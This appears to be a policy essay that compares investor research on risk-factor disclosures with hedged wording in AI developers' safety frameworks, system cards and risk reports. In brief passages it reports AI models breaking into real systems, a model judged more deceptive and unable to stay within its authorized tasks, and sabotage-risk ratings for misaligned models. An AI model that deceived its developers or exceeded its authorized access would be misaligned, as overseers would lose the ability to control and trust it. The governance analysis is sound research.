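One plausible cause is that the crisis frightened sound companies as well as weak ones into adding warnings. Suppose that before 2008, 40% of companies heading for trouble and 10% of sound companies warned that they might lose access to credit. Troubled companies were then four times as likely as sound ones to give the warning, a likelihood ratio of four. If the figures later rose to 80% and 60%, the warning would be more common, but the ratio would fall to about 1.3, and investors would learn less from each warning about whether a company was in trouble.

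S&P Global, a financial data company, calculated that the average risk factors section had almost tripled since 2006, to more than 11,000 words, while the rest of the annual report stayed about the same length. It attributed the growth to companies adding new risks as they arose to the old list.

### How much does specificity matter?

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, developed a score for how specific a warning is. Their software counts the names of people, places and organizations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and divides the total by the number of words. "Our firm has borrowed $100,000 from Microsoft" contains two of these details in seven words, so it scores 0.29. "Our firm has borrowed some amount of money from a supplier" would score zero, and it could appear in almost any company's report.

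The average risk factors section scored 0.054, or about five details per hundred words, which was lower than the rest of the annual report. The researchers also asked accounting students to rate a sample of the sections. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the score is a reasonable but rough substitute for a human reader.

They then examined 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 and measured how far each company's share price moved in the three days around the filing. They ignored the direction because a precise warning can turn out better or worse than investors had feared. Prices moved more when the warnings were more specific. An increase of one standard deviation in the specificity score, a fairly large difference between companies, went with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the average movement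 of 4%. Trading volume was also about 2% higher.

Companies that write specific warnings might have share prices that move more anyway. To test this, Hope and colleagues applied each company's 2006 specificity score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the risk section was compulsory. The scores did not predict how much prices moved for those earlier reports, so the warnings themselves probably had some effect.

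Numbers seemed to matter more than names. Sums of money and dates had the clearest effect, while the effect of names was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the Baxter case, Judge Easterbrook had good reasons not to make companies attach numbers to their warnings, but investors apparently find the numbers most useful.

Hope and colleagues found that companies with higher research spending wrote less specific warnings, presumably because details could help their competitors. When the researchers split the sample, they could detect the effect of specificity only among companies that reported no research spending. The difference between the two groups was clear for trading volume but not for prices. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they belong to the group for which the evidence is weaker.

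Specific warnings may also help professional analysts. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to give an optimistic, a pessimistic and a central value for each share. The range should be wider when the price is likely to end up further from the central value. In 627 cases, Hope and colleagues found that analysts achieved this only for companies whose warnings were among the most specific fifth. For the least specific fifth, the width of the range was only weakly related to how wrong the central value turned out to be.

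The ranges averaged 63% of the central value, and they were also slightly narrower, by about three percentage points, for companies with specific warnings. But all the analysts worked for one bank, and a company that is open in its annual report may also be more open when analysts call.

The score counts details whether or not they matter, so a company could raise it by adding the address of its headquarters. It also excludes plain numbers, which can be useful. If a system card reported that a model "solved 7 of 10 hacking tasks", the score would not count the result, but it would if the card gave the result as 70%.

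### What readers think before and after a harm

*The Effect of the Specificity of the Risk Disclosure Language* reports an experiment on what individual investors believe, which market data can't show. Participants thought a risk more likely to hurt a company when the company described it specifically. The difference shrank if they already knew something about the risk, as they might from the news. After the harm had happened, they judged managers less credible if the warning had been vague.

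A vague warning therefore makes a company look safer at first, but its managers lose some trust if the harm occurs. Managers who think the harm is unlikely, or who expect to have left by then, may accept that trade-off. A company whose risks are already in the news has less to gain from vagueness. Since the summer of 2026, for example, an AI developer that described break-ins by AI models in general terms could hardly have expected to keep its customers from thinking about them.

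The experiment also suggests that readers may overestimate a risk because it is described in detail. Naming its battery supplier doesn't make a carmaker more likely to lose that supplier. A detail is evidence of a larger risk only if the company would be more likely to include it when the risk is larger, and some details just make the danger easier to imagine.

### How researchers measure change

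A warning can contain many names and numbers and still be years out of date. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, introduced a score for how much a company changes its text from one annual report to the next. They applied it to the section where managers discuss the company's results, but it works on any text.

Jaccard similarity is the simplest measure of how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Research Affiliates, an investment firm, uses it to compare company filings. It is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a carmaker writes "We may lose our battery supplier" one year and "We may lose our battery supplier in June" the next. The two sentences share six words and use eight in all, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. Texts with identical vocabularies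 score one, and texts with no words in common score zero.

Brown and Tucker based their score on cosine similarity, which also takes account of how often each word appears. Each text becomes a list of word counts. The researcher multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. For the carmaker, this gives

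6 / (√6 × √8) ≈ 0.87

Neither measure accounts for meaning. If the carmaker changed only "may" to "will", the Jaccard similarity would be 5/7, or 0.71, almost the same as for adding "in June", even though the company would now be announcing a loss instead of mentioning a possibility. In a section of 11,000 words, changing "could happen" to "has happened" would hardly affect either score, though that change can decide a lawsuit.

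Even so, Brown and Tucker found that the amount a company changed its text was informative. Companies revised their text more after larger changes in their business, and share prices moved more when the revisions were larger. Analysts' earnings forecasts showed no connection to the size of the revisions. Over about a decade, the texts grew longer but changed less from year to year, and share prices reacted less to the changes.

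### The information investors missed

A change in a company's report can matter even if investors react weakly on the day of filing. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) examined the annual and quarterly reports of American public companies from 1995 to 2014. It sorted the companies by how similar each report was to the corresponding one a year earlier, then calculated the profit from buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and betting against those that had changed them most.

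This strategy would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models of share returns predicted, or up to 7% a year. When the researchers looked only at changes in the risk factors section, the figure was as high as 1.88 points a month, or more than 22% a year. That is the largest of several estimates, so it probably overstates what an investor could expect to earn. But changes in the reports also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies, which chance movements in share prices couldn't explain.

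One of their examples is Baxter, the company that had left its warnings unchanged in 2002 while its plants closed. In its annual report of February 23, 2010, Baxter changed its warning about its Colleague infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and food to patients. It had previously warned that the pumps might lead to additional charges, and now wrote that these charges might be "substantial" and include "significant asset impairments". It also mentioned recalls 50% more often than the year before.

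The share price barely moved for two months. In late April the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around these articles. The new warning was much better by the courts' standards than the one in *Asher*, because it addressed a particular product and changed when the risk changed. But it was little help to investors who didn't notice the new wording.

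Cohen and colleagues argue that this was typical. Across all companies, they found no significant price reaction when a changed report came out. The losses came later, when the bad news arrived. Companies' reports show last year's figures beside this year's, but don't do the same for warnings. The researchers also cite an estimate that investors downloaded the average annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times just after it was filed.

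Cohen gave Harvard Magazine (2019) another example. Apple's 2018 annual report warned about the US-China trade war, but its shares did not fall until weeks later, when the company made the same point in a public announcement. The magazine also reports that investors respond better when a company's report explains how the text has changed from the year before.

The researchers found that 86% of the changes made the text more negative, and the few positive changes predicted higher returns. A reader who knows only that a company has rewritten its risk factors should therefore become somewhat more worried. But much rewriting is routine, so the reader still has to check what changed.

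Quarterly reports make this easier, because a company has to update its risk factors in them only if something material has changed. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that companies that gave an update had significantly lower returns around the filing date than companies that didn't. Investors apparently treat an update as bad news, so they can reasonably treat its absence as mildly good news. This helps explain why Alphabet's April 2018 statement that its risk factors had undergone "no material changes" could mislead people even though it contained no new claim about privacy.

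Cohen's results seem to conflict with those of Beatty and colleagues, who concluded that risk factors had become less informative. Investor inattention could explain the fading price reactions whatever the quality of the warnings, but it can't explain why the warnings also became worse at predicting bankruptcy risk. Both groups may be right, because they measured different things. As companies added more warnings, the amount of warning could have become a poor guide to risk while edits to old passages remained a good one.

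### Why boilerplate lasts

Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, studied how the threat of lawsuits affected companies' risk warnings. Before 2005, most risk factors in annual reports were voluntary, and the main incentive to include them was the 1995 safe harbor. In those years, companies that were more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably. These differences narrowed after the SEC made the section compulsory.

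The convergence could mean that careless companies improved, that careful ones slackened, or both. In any case, the effort a company put into its warnings became a weaker indicator of its exposure to lawsuits. This is a version of the pooling problem, in which everyone sends the same signal. Something similar may happen to safety frameworks. Publishing one voluntarily used to distinguish a company from its competitors, but now that California requires large developers to publish a framework, having one shows mainly that a company is obeying the law.

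Lawsuits also give companies more reason to add warnings than to remove them. Cohen and colleagues note that shareholder suits have mostly concerned bad news that a company left out. An extra warning may defeat such a suit and takes little effort to write, while deleting an old one brings almost no benefit and would look terrible if the harm then happened. Campbell and colleagues cite earlier work by Nelson and Pritchard, which found that companies very rarely remove a risk once they have disclosed it. Warnings therefore accumulate. Hope and colleagues found that as the sections grew, companies added specific details more slowly than they added words.

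Companies also face some pressure to make their warnings specific. The SEC's staff write to companies whose warnings seem too general. In one letter, a reviewer told Eagle Materials, which makes building products, that its warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic". Shareholders can also use these letters in lawsuits. Investors who accused Credit Suisse of hiding its exposure to mortgage-backed securities cited an SEC letter that criticized the bank's risk factors, and the bank settled for $70 million in 2011. In 2015, shareholders sued the online furniture seller Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its competitor Overstock.

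It is hard to tell how much effect this pressure has. The Credit Suisse case was about hidden losses, so vague wording alone might have cost the bank nothing. American Express won its case despite a warning that the judges considered close to boilerplate. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that giving a generic warning is seldom expensive but that omitting a warning might be.

### Can regulators make the warnings shorter?

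In August 2020 the SEC changed its rules to try to improve the risk factor section. Companies must now discuss "material" risks rather than the "most significant" ones. They must organize the risks under headings and put any that could apply to almost every company at the end, under the title "General Risk Factors". If the section runs to more than 15 pages, they must also summarize it in no more than two.

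The separate heading is clever because it asks a company to identify its own boilerplate, but the company decides what goes there. Courts give little weight to boilerplate, so a company that wants its warnings to count in a lawsuit has a reason to call them specific. The rule also sets no maximum length. A company whose section is already too long can comply by adding a two-page summary, and it chooses which risks the summary includes. Requiring companies to mark what they changed since the previous year would be a more direct remedy, because investors tend to miss those changes.

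Paul Atkins has suggested a new safe harbor for companies that don't report the effects of highly publicized events. It could remove some useless text, since investors already know about pandemics and wars, and a warning that such events are bad for business has a likelihood ratio close to one. But investors may not know how an event will affect a particular company. For example, they had already heard of the trade war when Apple issued its 2018 warning, and the informative part was what the trade war meant for Apple. A rule that let companies leave out such effects would remove some of the most informative text in the risk section along with the useless text.

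### What carries over to AI safety documents

Researchers can't simply repeat these studies on system cards, because a developer usually publishes the card when it releases the model. If Alphabet's shares move that day, investors may be responding to the model's abilities, its price or something unrelated to AI.

Share prices would also be an incomplete measure of what the public needs to know, because they reflect what a company is likely to earn for its owners. Readers could learn a lot from a caveat about the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, yet the caveat could have little effect on the share price, since the company might never have to pay for the harm.

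The small number of documents is another obstacle. Hope and colleagues used almost 15,000 annual reports to detect an effect a fiftieth the size of an ordinary price movement. METR found only twelve companies with safety frameworks. Even if researchers had a good measure of how readers responded, they could not detect such a small effect in a dozen documents. Severe harms are also rare, so it is hard to test whether caveats predict them the way changes to annual reports predict bankruptcies.

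The methods are more useful than the numerical results. A reader can count the dates, percentages and named tests in a caveat, or compare a new system card with the previous one. There are also few enough documents to read every change instead of relying on a score. Anthropic's record of changes to its policy should help readers as comparative language helps investors. But Anthropic decides how to describe each change, so comparing the full texts is safer.

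Similarity scores also depend on companies starting from last year's report, as they usually do now, though that may not last. When they do, a new phrase suggests that someone had a reason to add it. If an AI company had a model draft each system card from scratch, the wording would differ every time, and a low similarity score would no longer mean much. Readers would then have to compare the claims rather than the wording, for example by checking whether a test result has disappeared or whether a danger ruled out in the last card is now described as only "unlikely".

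## What do hedged words in a safety framework leave the company free to do?

A reader can tell how much a safety framework promises by listing the actions that would break each clause. Many clauses about pausing, safeguards and changing the rules forbid very little, though a few forbid more than their cautious wording suggests. In nearly all of them, the company decides whether the condition for acting has been met.

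### When would a company have to pause?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has the bluntest wording. It instructs the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would break this rule if it kept developing a Critical model before specifying them.

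The halt could be short, because it ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which might mean only writing them down. Another clause requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI couldn't just write a plan and carry on, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The instruction to halt also appears in a column of "guidelines", a word that would help OpenAI defend itself if anyone accused it of a breach.

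Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was much looser. Under it, if a model set off one of the company's alerts and the company lacked adequate safeguards for that model, its response "may" involve putting deployment or further development on hold, so the company would comply whether it paused or not.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two firm commitments to delay. Both depend on competitors and concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor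 with such a model can make that argument about risk, it must match their precautions and delay until it does.

If Anthropic and one careless competitor are about level, the first commitment doesn't apply because the competitor is close, and the second doesn't apply because the competitor is careless. Anthropic may therefore continue. It may also continue if it doesn't know how careful the competitor is, which is probably the usual situation, since companies keep much of their safety and security work private. In cases the commitments don't cover, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", which it could satisfy by seriously discussing a pause and then deciding against it.

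An outsider would also struggle to prove a breach. Anthropic breaks the first commitment only if it has clear evidence of its lead and goes ahead anyway, and most of that evidence would be in its own files.

### What safeguards must come before release?

Under OpenAI's framework, models at the High level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and top management can approve or reject it.

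The word "must" in this clause does rule out releasing a High model with no safeguards, or without deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. It doesn't clearly rule out releasing a model with poor safeguards that OpenAI has judged sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The framework's requirements for safeguards against misaligned models are also central to a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

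OpenAI's promise to have third parties test its safeguards is weaker still, because it applies only "if we deem" that a release warrants it and if high-quality testing is available. OpenAI can therefore release models without outside tests as long as it never decides that one warrants them.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed general release of a model at a capability threshold "only after the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The words "only after" meant that a general release without that finding would have been a breach. But the clause left the company free to choose the body, and it did not cover internal use or a release to selected customers.

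In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out a further gap. Google DeepMind required a safety case for each threshold the model "has reached", and they add the unstated "we believe" before "the model". If the company's tests miss a dangerous ability, it can release the model without safeguards and still comply. This applies to every framework based on capability thresholds, so the quality of the tests matters as much as the wording of the promise.

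Anthropic's clause on chemical and biological weapons is the firmest of the safeguard clauses, even though it says Anthropic "cannot make guarantees" about adaptive attackers. The company promises to "maintain or improve on" a named set of protections, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons. Removing the filters or replacing them with weaker ones would break the promise, whatever competitors were doing. If Anthropic gave them access, outside researchers could check whether new filters were weaker by attacking them and the old ones in the same way. The caveat leaves the promise intact because it covers only the result, which depends partly on attackers, and not the filters, which Anthropic controls.

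### A weak word can make a promise stronger

The effect of a hedge depends on where it is in the sentence. "If a model could help build a weapon, we will pause" is a stronger promise than "if a model is likely to help build a weapon, we will pause", because a possibility is enough to trigger it. A company can therefore weaken a promise by making its condition harder to meet, while leaving the words "we will pause" unchanged.

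Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had three definitions in five months. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives: either Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or progress was twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

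In July, version 3.4 made the second alternative harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must seem "likely" instead of possible. The company explained that it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement, which would not include AI tools only keeping a slowing field at its old pace. The distinction is reasonable, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the firm commitments to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold, so the July edit also narrowed those commitments.

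Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met even the narrower threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Whether it must delay now depends mainly on what it knows about its competitors.

An edit to a safety commitment doesn't always loosen it. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The model now has to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, not just give "significant" help to a capable team, which makes the threshold harder to reach. But the weapon now only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far beyond it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. A reader therefore can't tell from the text whether the new rule is looser overall.

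### What would break an amendment clause?

Anthropic's amendment clause requires the company to make policy changes public, get its board's approval, and record the differences. The clause doesn't require advance notice, so the company could publish a weaker rule and rely on it the same day. It also doesn't require the record to be detailed. The change log has more than a page on the October 2024 revision, but only two sentences and a link to a separate explanation for the "comprehensive rewrite" of February 2026.

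OpenAI can also amend its framework to remove a whole subject. The change log shows that in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks, saying the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI still has rules elsewhere against using its products for political manipulation, but extraordinary persuasive ability in a model would no longer trigger any requirement under the framework. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but because this was only an expectation, failing to do so would not be a breach.

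An amendment can weaken other clauses, as when Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function." Releasing a model without consulting the named councils would have been easy to identify as a departure from the framework, but almost any committee could be an appropriate governance function.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Collman and colleagues also quote Anthropic's promise to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Of the five companies whose frameworks they examined, only Anthropic had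 ever promised to prepare for a pause in this way, and it had removed that promise by March 2025.

The promise to prepare for a pause may have been more useful to outsiders than the promise to pause. A company can go years without having to pause, but at any time its finances are either ready for a pause or not, so an investor could have asked Anthropic how many months it could afford to go without a new model.

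In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic left the promise to pause in place but loosened the rules for deciding when it applied. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, dropped a sixfold safety buffer, and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. The company had found that the three-month schedule made its teams spend time running frequent tests that they could have spent improving them. This is good evidence that a precise promise can interfere with safety work.

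Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The same revision narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month, Anthropic applied the standard to a model for the first time. The company argued that the dangers in question didn't depend on such thefts. That may be right, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just before having to meet it.

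Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework ended the company's unilateral promise in February 2026. Anthropic now says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because pausing alone could leave the least careful developers ahead. The company conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 cites this decision as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By November 24 the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

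Anthropic's argument is a good reason to avoid an absolute promise, but it doesn't justify an exception as wide as the current one, which also lets the company continue when it doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Anthropic could have promised to pause unless it had evidence that a careless competitor was close behind. Under the current wording, it has to pause only if it has evidence about what competitors are doing.

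### What three studies found

The SaferAI assessment of twelve frameworks shows how common loose wording is. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for every score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its framework, which dropped its unilateral promise.

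The researchers also found that it was often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it, and that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Publishing a maximum acceptable risk would help readers notice later changes, because the company would have to raise the figure openly to relax it. However, the scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how well it would work.

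In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework's wording requires, encourages or merely allows, and compared the framework with a large MIT catalog of AI risks. They concluded that it calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks, encourages the release of systems whose dangerous abilities fall below the High level, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

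The first criticism is a little unfair, since OpenAI wrote the framework for a few extreme dangers and handles others elsewhere. The last criticism is the most serious, and the text supports it. The framework only lets the Safety Advisory Group make recommendations, so overruling the group would comply with the document. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, which provides some protection, but that protection depends more on the committee than on the framework's wording.

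Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what 16 companies did after signing eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. In one vague promise, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The researchers couldn't tell from the text what would count as keeping such a promise, so they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

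The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and eleven companies scored 0%.

These figures measure what companies disclosed as much as what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but kept the details secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would have scored zero. Some of the signers also develop few models. Still, the study shows that the vagueness made the promises nearly impossible to check. Even after a detailed search, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a company had ignored a promise or kept it without saying so. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

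### What happens if a competitor moves first?

OpenAI's framework makes an exception for the situation that worries Anthropic. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

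This clause rules out more than the word "could" suggests. OpenAI would break it if it loosened its safeguards secretly, in response to a rumor about a competitor, or all the way to the competitor's level. OpenAI's promise is also stronger than Anthropic's when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because OpenAI's normal requirements still apply then and Anthropic's commitments to delay do not.

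Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose that OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a competitor releases a similar model whose filters stop 80. OpenAI's last condition would allow it to weaken its filters until they stop only 81. If the competitor's filters later stopped only 60, OpenAI could lower its own to 61.

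The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company applies such a test only to itself. If ten developers each loosened their safeguards and added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would add about five points. A clause that limited the combined risk from all developers would solve this problem, but no company can measure or control that risk alone.

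The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has defended flexibility on other grounds, citing "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged" in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. A company that had fixed its tests in 2023 would now be using tests that almost every new model passes. This is a good argument for letting companies change their methods, but a weaker one for letting them decide later whether to act at all, because a company can promise not to release a model above a stated level of risk before it knows how it will measure that risk.

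Both companies have also argued that the answer has to come from outside any single firm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The day before Anthropic published that view, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Within three months, both companies had paused some of their work without waiting for governments or each other.

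### Does the wording predict what companies do?

OpenAI's framework required only part of the company's response to Astra in August 2026. The framework requires additional safeguards for any model that has reached the Critical level or that the company forecasts will reach it, so OpenAI arguably had to pause the work that fell short of its new security controls. Telling the public was voluntary, because the framework requires disclosure only for major deployments and OpenAI had not released Astra.

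OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. It didn't have to in August, because it had not yet found that the model was Critical. Once it reached that conclusion on September 1, it had to halt development unless it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It described such safeguards in the same announcement, so it could argue that the requirement to halt ended as soon as it began. The strongest pause clause in any of these frameworks may therefore never have required OpenAI to stop for even a day.

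The company nonetheless made real sacrifices for caution that summer. Its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs, Constantin reported. It also paused some of its most advanced training, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The pause followed both the Hugging Face break-in and the findings about Astra, so the framework was probably not the only reason.

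The next test case was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

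It is hard to tell whether the framework obliged OpenAI to shelve the model. If the company had concluded that its safeguards against a misaligned model were insufficient, releasing it would have breached the framework. But the framework sets no threshold for deception, so OpenAI could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same test results. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned product, but much weaker evidence that it did so because of the wording.

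OpenAI's hedged wording has sometimes indicated what the company would do next. In September, on the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues certain kinds of advanced training. It didn't specify who should require it, and OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's process and as a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

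Anthropic's conduct is even harder to predict from its written commitments. It dropped its unilateral promise in February, but *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after two security incidents. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

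Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes Anthropic's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral", so he evidently doesn't think the policy required them. The delay may also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

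One explanation is that companies respond more to events than to their own documents. The summer's pauses came after AI models had broken into real systems, when both companies faced public criticism and the prospect of regulation. Anthropic had dropped its promise by then, and OpenAI's was untested. A few decisions at two companies can't show that wording has no effect, especially since nobody outside them knows which releases a framework prevented.

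A precise goal may matter even when it isn't binding. Anthropic calls the targets in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments". But in February 2026 it set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 for finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on October 6. Anthropic graded its own work, but because the goal had a date and a standard of comparison, readers would have noticed if the company had missed it.

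A voluntary pause can reveal more about a company's intentions than obedience to a rule, since the company could have continued without breaking its word. But it is a poorer guide to the company's next decision, when the competition may be closer or someone else may be in charge. Amodei hopes to formalize Anthropic's recent steps over time, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January. Until Anthropic changes its own policy, it could start training in January even if its security had not improved. That would break one of its two commitments to delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that all of them were being more careful.

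## What do the caveats in system cards and risk reports reveal?

Most rules in a safety framework apply only once the company has decided how dangerous a model is. Companies publish those decisions in system cards and risk reports, with caveats about how sure they are. Several caveats from 2026 meet at least some of the courts' four criteria, because they concern a particular model and changed when the evidence did. The overall ratings, such as "very low" and "low", are harder to use. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings and mostly agreed with them, but found the evidence behind them weak.

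### What a risk report covers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, describes the company's models as of July 15. One of them, an internal model called Model 2, was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, the best model Anthropic had offered to customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release it. Developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model, so people who read only system cards might never have heard of Model 2.

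The rules for these reports are new. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic revised its policy on the dates a report covers, on redactions, and on governance and review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, did not ask for an external review of the August report. METR still reviewed two sections of that report.

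### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, will contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models the company had deployed that summer. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

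Anthropic published its next rating in June, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It said the risk "remains" very low, though releasing Fable 5 to everyone had created new ways for harm to arise. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic used "very low" in each of the first three documents, so the words after it were more informative. "Not fully negligible" would fit any capable model. "Higher than for previous models" indicates an increase, which a reader can compare with the test results. The June caveat also gives a cause, the general release of Fable 5.

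Anthropic's risk ratings did not follow its alignment test results. Mythos Preview behaved better in the tests than earlier models, yet Anthropic rated its risk higher, presumably because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, but the rating stayed the same. Anthropic raised it only after models had broken into real systems. The higher August rating covered Mythos 5 as well as Model 2, so Anthropic had partly changed its mind about a model it had already rated. That is a good sign, since a company that wrote ratings only to protect itself would have had little reason to raise one.

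Readers can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low". The June system card originally described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary sixteen days later. Someone would probably have noticed the mismatch sooner if the two ratings had been 1% and 0.1%. If readers resemble the volunteers in the climate experiment, who gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability, many would not have noticed the correction.

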